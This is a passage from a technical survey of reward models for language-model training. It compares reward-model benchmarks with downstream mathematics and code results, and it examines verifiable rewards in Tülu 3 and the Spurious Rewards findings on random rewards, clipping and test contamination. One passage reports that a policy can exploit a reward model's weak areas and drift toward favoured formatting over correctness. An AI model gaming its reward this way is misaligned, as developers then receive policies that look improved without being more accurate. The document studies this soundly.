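In mathematics, ArmoRM scored 98.7% on the older test but 71% on the one by Frick and colleagues, although both use MATH problems. On code, its score fell from 96% to 54%. Part of the drop comes from difficulty, because Frick and colleagues mostly left out problems that a model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. ArmoRM may also have been trained on data that resembles the older test. Even so, 54% is close to guessing, and most of the other reward models did little better on code.

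The bottom row shows a baseline that prefers the longer answer. On code it was right 31% of the time, so always choosing the shorter program would have been right about 69% of the time. Only OffsetBias-8B did better than that. In mathematics, length did not predict correctness. A reward model with a strong bias toward longer answers would therefore produce mostly wrong labels on code like this and roughly random ones in mathematics.

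InternLM2-7B was right on 44% of the code pairs, and in the experiments of Dou and colleagues, the Llama policy solved 28 fewer HumanEval problems after training with it. But it also raised both code scores of the InternLM3 policy, and InternLM2-20B, which was right on 58% of the code pairs, lowered code scores slightly more on average. Across the four reward models that the two studies share, the correlation between accuracy on the checked pairs and the average benchmark change is −0.56 in mathematics and 0.29 in code. Four models are too few to prove anything, but accuracy on these pairs would not have been a useful predictor of the benchmark changes in that experiment.

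They predicted the human votes better. The table's figures give a correlation with the rating of 0.75 for the MATH pairs and 0.41 for the MBPP-Plus pairs. Scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the rating. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, and they suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training.

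A reward model that does well with voters can still cause an alignment tax. InternLM2-7B came third of nine in the votes, but it lowered 17 of 20 benchmark scores in Dou and colleagues' study. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a policy, although one used DPO and the other PPO. A developer who chose a reward model by its likely popularity could have picked InternLM2-7B, which did the most harm to benchmark scores.

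*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on over 18,000 pairs of answers to real users' requests. Its scores tracked best-of-N results more closely than the original *RewardBench* scores did. But the better answer in each pair is determined by GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, so the test does not directly measure whether a reward model recognizes a correct solution.

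### Matching the style

Two answers by the same model can still differ in length and layout. *RM-Bench* controls for this by presenting every answer in three styles. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each of about 1,330 prompts yields nine comparisons, three of them between answers in the same style. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat chance when the style favored the wrong answer.

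The results agree fairly well with those of Frick and colleagues, particularly on code:

| Reward model | Mathematics, matched styles test | MATH pairs | Code, matched styles test | MBPP-Plus pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 71.4 | 73 | 49.7 | 44 |
| InternLM2-20B | 66.8 | 70 | 56.7 | 58 |
| Skywork-8B | 60.6 | 70 | 54.5 | 52 |

The first and third columns average over all nine comparisons. The two tests use different problems and answers, so their agreement makes it more likely that these reward models perform close to chance on code. *RM-Bench* reports a strong correlation with policy performance, but the mathematics results of Dou and colleagues for these three reward models do not fit that pattern.

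### From choosing answers to training on them

*RewardBench 2* pairs one right answer with three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, about 70% of them previously unpublished requests from real users. Earlier tests often reused prompts from the benchmarks they were meant to predict, which makes a high correlation with those benchmarks less impressive. *RewardBench 2* has no code section, but its mathematics section has 183 prompts. Language models wrote both the right and the wrong solutions to these, so a reward model can't separate them by whether a human or a machine wrote them, and the researchers checked every item by hand.

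In the best-of-N study, Tülu 3 8B SFT, a checkpoint based on Llama 3.1 8B, generated 16 answers to each problem. Each of the 113 reward models selected one, and the researchers scored the selected answers on seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their averages over those benchmarks. Scores on the mathematics section correlated particularly well with GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ results, even though the section contains no programming.

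The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak checkpoint. Stronger chat models got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference, and results on different benchmarks were no longer correlated. The correlation of 0.87 may therefore not hold for stronger policies.

RewardBench 2 then trained the same checkpoint with PPO against 17 reward models. The last column gives the average score over nine tasks, which was 54.1 before PPO.

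| Reward models | Number | Test score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

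Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the test score and the PPO result is 0.72, but it falls to −0.72 without the three trained on reversed preferences. The researchers also ran the older tests on the same reward models, and they predict the PPO results no better. With the same three models excluded, the correlation is −0.81 for *RewardBench* and −0.72 for both *RM-Bench* and the correctness pairs of Frick and colleagues. Best-of-16 results, which come from the policy's own answers, correlate at −0.54 with the PPO results.

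The negative values come mostly from the last two rows. Among the nine reward models in the first row, test scores span almost 19 points but PPO results span only 1.2, so there is little difference in PPO results to predict. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from several settings, which may have narrowed the range further. Changes in mathematics and code scores could also cancel out in the nine-task average. On this evidence, developers can use a test to rule out a very bad reward model, but it is little use for choosing among decent ones.

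### Does the reward model need to match the policy?

The three reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest test scores and best-of-16 results. But after PPO, the policies trained with them averaged 55.6, only 1.5 points above the starting checkpoint, compared with 60.1 for the first row of the table. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

The researchers conclude that the reward model should share the policy's lineage. The mismatch they tested was within one model family, since the policy and these reward models all descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ in their later training. They did not run PPO across families such as Llama and Qwen, because a reward model with a different tokenizer is harder to connect to the policy.

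A separate experiment suggests a possible reason for the poor PPO results. The researchers collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had the reward models rank them. Reward models that shared a base model ranked answers from that model, or a close relative, somewhat higher than other reward models did. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct might therefore push the Tülu policy towards Llama's style of answering and make its answers less accurate, but nobody has shown that this caused the poor results.

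All the runs also started from one policy, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a mismatch between policy and reward model from some other fault in reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model would help, because a mismatch effect should then favour the Llama-based ones. Dou and colleagues' results count against a general rule that matching works better, because their Llama policy did better with the Qwen-based WorldPM-72B than with the Llama-based Skywork-8B.

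### Accurate scores, slow learning

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, but the spread of its scores also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to write, PPO and similar methods improve the policy slowly, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks those answers.

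With just two possible answers, the reason is easy to see. Let $p$ be the probability of the right answer and $\Delta$ the amount by which its score exceeds that of the wrong one. The variance of the reward, and the rate at which expected reward rises with the log-odds $\theta$ of the right answer, are

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=p(1-p)\Delta^2,\qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d\theta}=p(1-p)\Delta.$$

As $\Delta$ shrinks, so does each update.

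Suppose a policy solves each of 100 problems half the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Reward model A ranks the right answer first on all 100 problems, but only by 0.1 points. Reward model B ranks it first on 80 problems and last on 20, always by 1 point. Treat the problems as independent, leave out the KL penalty, and measure training time as the number of updates times the step size. Following the gradient then gives these accuracies:

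| Reward model | Test accuracy | Policy at the start | At time 20 | At time 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 62% | 94% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 76% | 80% |

Although reward model B makes the policy worse on 20 problems, it produces the better policy until about time 61, when reward model A overtakes it. A developer who stopped at time 20 would conclude that B, the less accurate reward model, was better.

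In this example, multiplying A's scores by ten would remove its disadvantage, and many training programs rescale rewards. Rescaling helps less when the size of the score gap depends on how the answers differ. If a reward model separates plain from formatted answers by 2 points and right from wrong solutions by 0.1, the first gap remains twenty times the second at any scale, and training will mostly change the formatting. The size of the gaps also matters less for DPO, which uses only the ranking once the pairs are chosen. That may be one reason accuracy predicted the results of Frick and colleagues better than it predicted the PPO results.

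The policy also matters, because $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a problem it solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 99% of the time. A scoring error on the second problem has about 1/25 of the effect on the log-odds, but a test counts both errors equally. The same reward model can therefore produce a wide spread of scores for one policy and a narrow one for another, so the best reward model depends on the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) likewise argues that measures such as ranking accuracy are too coarse because they treat every error as harmful. Low spread might explain why the Llama-based reward models trained the Tülu policy so poorly, but the *RewardBench 2* experiments did not measure it.

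### A test that could forecast mathematics and code scores

A reward-model test meant to predict changes in GSM8K or HumanEval scores should use answers from the policy that the developer plans to train, since the reward model will have to compare those answers. A program should label them by checking the final number or running unit tests, because preference labels may reflect clarity or tone. Each correct answer should be paired with an incorrect one of similar length and layout. Otherwise, a reward model that scores shorter programs higher could pass the code section without detecting bugs.

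No test described above meets all three conditions. Frick and colleagues come close by pairing checked answers from the same model, but they did not match length. *RM-Bench* matches style but uses solutions by GPT-4o. A developer could combine the two methods by sampling a few dozen solutions per problem from the policy, checking them automatically, and comparing only those of similar length and format. Recording score gaps as well as rankings would also show whether the reward model's scores differ more between right and wrong solutions than between styles.

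The test's prompts should resemble the training prompts too, which for Dou and colleagues were mostly ordinary chat requests.

Testing a reward model only once, before training, may still miss the damage, because the policy's answers change. Ivison and colleagues compared four reward models on GSM8K solutions written by the starting checkpoint. The 70B model trained on mixed data was the best at picking correct solutions, but it produced one of the two weakest policies on GSM8K. Repeating the test on answers from intermediate checkpoints could show whether the reward model started scoring wrong solutions above correct ones during training.

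## Tülu 3 and Spurious Rewards (2024–2025): answer checkers and random scores in place of a preference model

Training without a preference model helps show what one contributes. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, rewarded answers that passed an automatic check, and an 8B policy gained 3.3 points on GSM8K. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, assigned rewards at random, and one policy gained 21.4 points on the competition problems of MATH-500. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so a higher score after training does not show that a preference model can tell right solutions from wrong ones. However, random rewards mostly failed on other model families, and contaminated test data probably explains part of the gain.

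### A program that checks the answer

Tülu 3 is the Allen Institute for AI's successor to Tülu 2, built on Llama 3.1 in three sizes. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, Lambert and colleagues added a stage that they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It keeps the usual objective and its KL penalty but replaces the reward model with a checking function:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the answer passes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

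The roughly 30,000 prompts included 7,473 from the GSM8K training set, 7,500 from the MATH training set, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can test. For GSM8K, the program extracts the final number and compares it with the known answer. A match earns 10 points, however tidy or messy the solution is.

The table gives scores before and after this stage, which started from the DPO model at each size. HumanEval scores are pass@10.

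| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after | 405B before | 405B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 68.2 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 97.2 | 95.9 |

At 8B, the GSM8K gain is about 2.4 standard errors. The MATH gain is about 1.7 if all 5,000 test problems were used, and the IFEval gain is well within the noise. Lambert and colleagues chose the final 8B checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores, which favours those two results. The GSM8K training prompts included the same eight worked examples as the test, so some of that gain may come from practice with the format.

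The 405B model shows the clearest alignment tax. DPO lowered its MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, a drop of about 3.6 standard errors, and the checker stage then raised it to 67.3. But DPO raised its GSM8K score slightly, from 93.6 to 94.2.

Even this stage used a reward model for initialization. PPO needs a value model, a second network that estimates how much reward a partly written answer will earn. Lambert and colleagues got their best GSM8K and average scores when they initialized the value model from a reward model instead of the DPO model.

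### Adding the reward model's score to the check

Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the checker's 10 points. They trained on GSM8K with six strengths of KL penalty and found that the checker's reward alone gave better GSM8K results. The combined reward made scores noisier, especially the average over all benchmarks. They published these results only as a plot, without numerical values.

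The formula for the optimal policy suggests a reason. With the checker alone, all correct answers to a problem earn the same reward, so their probabilities keep the same proportions to each other. Adding a reward-model score $r$ multiplies the odds of one correct answer over another by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the strongest penalty they tried, a lead of one point multiplies those odds by about 22,000. Real training stops far short of the optimum, but it pushes in the same direction. On a problem that the policy always solves, the checker exerts no pressure, while the combined reward still pushes towards whatever style the reward model scores highest. A wrong answer would outrank a right one only if the reward model scored it more than 10 points higher. The combined reward can therefore do harm even if this almost never happens.

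*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares checkers, reward models and combinations of the two on mathematics. Simply combining them worked poorly there too, and training on the reward model alone was brittle. A more structured combination that ties the reward model's scores to the checker's result did better. It also beat two language models used as checkers, one of them Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in all three training settings.

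For example, such a combination might let the reward model set the reward only between 0.9 and 1.1 for answers that pass the checker and between −0.1 and 0.1 for answers that fail. A wrong answer could then never score higher than a right one, but the reward model could still rank two failed attempts, which a checker alone would score equally. This matters most on hard problems, where every sampled answer may fail.

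Later training runs also use both kinds of reward. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a run with checkers for mathematics, code and instruction following, plus two verifiers of general quality. The mathematics reward and both quality rewards rose during training, while the code reward fluctuated. These rewards were measured on training prompts, so they do not show whether the quality verifiers lowered benchmark accuracy.

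### Errors in the checker

An answer checker can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reduces this problem by using a language model to recheck only the rejected answers. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and over 98% of the accepted answers were still correct.

A checker can also accept a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, human experts re-examined answers that a checker had passed. They judged 28% to be false positives on problems that took two attempts to produce both a pass and a fail, and 49% on problems that took five to eight. GSM8K and MATH scores would hardly reflect this kind of error, because those benchmarks also grade only the final answer.

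Despite these errors, DPO on checker-labelled pairs raised the MATH-500 score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 29.0 to 36.5 with two sampled answers per problem. Sampling 16 answers produced three times as many training pairs, but the score rose only to 33.6. Qwen3-4B's score hardly changed with two answers, going from 84.6 to 84.2. So reliable labels do not guarantee a gain, at least for a model that already solves most of the test.

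### Rewards by coin toss

Shao and colleagues tested rewards much less accurate than an imperfect answer checker. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialized mathematics model, with five different rewards, each scored 0 or 1. The training settings stayed the same, including 16 answers per problem and no KL penalty, but the runs that rewarded incorrect answers used only problems whose majority answer was wrong. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

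| Reward | What earns a 1 | Change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The known right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | A majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute, started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points with correct rewards, but stayed roughly flat with incorrect and random ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained from informative rewards, but one of the uninformative rewards lowered its score by 11.5 points.

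Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to habits the models acquired in pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the score to about 59.5%, which accounts for roughly 10 points of the 21.4-point gain.

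Spurious Rewards tested this explanation by directly changing the model's use of Python. Making the model begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without training. The same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding boxed answers only when the solution contained no Python eliminated the gain from the format reward. Under the same restriction, the incorrect reward still improved the MATH-500 score, so code cannot be the whole explanation. Training may also encourage the model to repeat itself less.

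### How random rewards can change a policy

It is not obvious why a coin toss should strengthen any habit. GRPO converts the rewards for a group of answers into advantages,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

and makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If the rewards are random, each answer's expected advantage is zero, and the pushes should cancel out over many answers.

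Shao and colleagues trace the remaining effect to the clipping rule that GRPO shares with PPO. In their runs, an update stopped pushing a token upwards once its probability had risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.85 never does, because its limit would be 1.02. The rule therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so random rewards favour what the model already tends to write. When the researchers switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs still improved by chance.

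Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. They bound the effect of clipping and conclude that it is too weak to teach the model anything useful. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy's output less varied, which does not by itself raise accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. The Llama result is stronger evidence that the effect extends beyond Qwen models, because QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team.

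The policy's earlier training matters even within a model family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after 5 billion more tokens of selected, higher-quality text. The results differed even though both checkpoints learned from the same answers and random rewards.

### Contaminated tests and low starting scores

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have benefited from having seen some of the test problems before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, neither model reproduced the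 rest of any problem word for word.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved its results. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse. Unlike the MATH-500 problems, however, the new ones are long calculations with no text to interpret, so memorization may not explain the whole difference in results.

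Shao and colleagues' own results also suggest this. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces memorized answers to the model's middle layers, 18 to 20, which trigger the retrieval of a stored solution. The researchers could strengthen or suppress the performance that came from contamination by scaling certain values in this retrieval circuit. This is more direct evidence of memorization than a comparison of test scores.

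Memorization doesn't require an exact copy of the test. Nathan Lambert, who co-authored both main studies in this section, suggests in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that Qwen may have learned from problems with the same wording but different numbers. That would explain why the model stays accurate when the numbers in a familiar problem change. It stops using code when the same problem is set in a different story.

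A low starting score can also inflate the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the score that ordinary prompting achieves without training. Training with random rewards produced a final score of 70.8%, only 6.4 points above the 64.4% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached with the sentence about Python. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template lowers the scores of Qwen's base models and that much of the apparent gain comes from the models adapting to it.

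The problem also affects Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its starting score on MATH-500 is 29.0 in *Mining or Synthesis?*, 36.8 in *Spurious Rewards* and 51.8 in Dou and colleagues' comparison of reward models. This 22.8-point range is larger than the gain from random rewards.

Incorrect rewards can also lower accuracy, as *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports after training on labels that were all verified to be wrong. The average reward during training was still 149% higher than with correct labels, because the model earned rewards for mistakes it already tended to make. Shao and colleagues suspect that many of their own incorrect labels were close to the right answer, so matching them still required mostly sound reasoning. This might explain why the two results differ.

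*Spurious Rewards* states in its revised abstract of February 2026 that the large gains from random rewards on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### What a comparison of preference models needs

Suppose a developer trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a preference model and its MATH-500 score rises by 20 points. A coin toss produced 21.4, so the rise is no evidence that the preference model can judge mathematics. A random-reward run with otherwise identical settings splits the change into two parts:

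$$S_{\text{pref}}-S_{\text{start}}=\big(S_{\text{random}}-S_{\text{start}}\big)+\big(S_{\text{pref}}-S_{\text{random}}\big).$$

Only the gain beyond what random scores produce can come from information in the preference model's scores. Shao and colleagues gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, a difference of 7.7. With 500 problems, 7.7 points is about 2.8 standard errors, so the correct answers probably helped, but by much less than the total gain suggests.

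The second part may still have little to do with correctness. The incorrect reward beat the format reward by 10.3 points on the same policy, although neither favours right answers. A gap of that size between two preference models would look like strong evidence that one was better at mathematics. To check whether it was, researchers would need to test directly whether each model ranks the policy's correct solutions above its wrong ones, in addition to doing the random-reward run.

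The control also has to use the same training method. Under DPO, random labels make each answer in a pair equally likely to win, so the expected loss is smallest at a margin of zero, which is where training starts. Random labels should therefore leave a DPO policy unchanged on average. Under PPO and GRPO, clipping can cause random rewards to change the policy even on average. For these methods, a developer could shuffle the preference model's scores among the answers to each prompt, which would preserve the size and spread of the rewards but remove any connection to the answers' content.

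Testing a single policy family is also not enough. An experiment on Qwen2.5-Math alone would suggest that almost any reward improves mathematics, while one on OLMo2-7B alone would suggest that correctness matters a great deal. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a baseline with spurious rewards.

None of the reward-model comparisons in the earlier sections included a random-reward run. *RewardBench 2* came closest, with three reward models trained on reversed preferences. The best policy trained with one of these models still scored 2.3 points above its starting checkpoint, averaged over nine tasks.

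This objection applies to gains, because memorized answers and useful habits raise scores. They cannot explain why most of the policies that Dou and colleagues trained with conventional reward models ended with lower scores in mathematics and code than they started with. If anything, they would make the tax look smaller. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with one of those reward models, even though its base version could complete 21.2% of the truncated problems from memory.

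A random-reward run would still help to interpret such losses, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also lost accuracy when its reward carried no useful information. If a policy trained with a preference model is no less accurate than one trained on shuffled scores, the training procedure may have caused the loss. The preference model's scores are the likelier cause if the policy is clearly less accurate across repeated runs.
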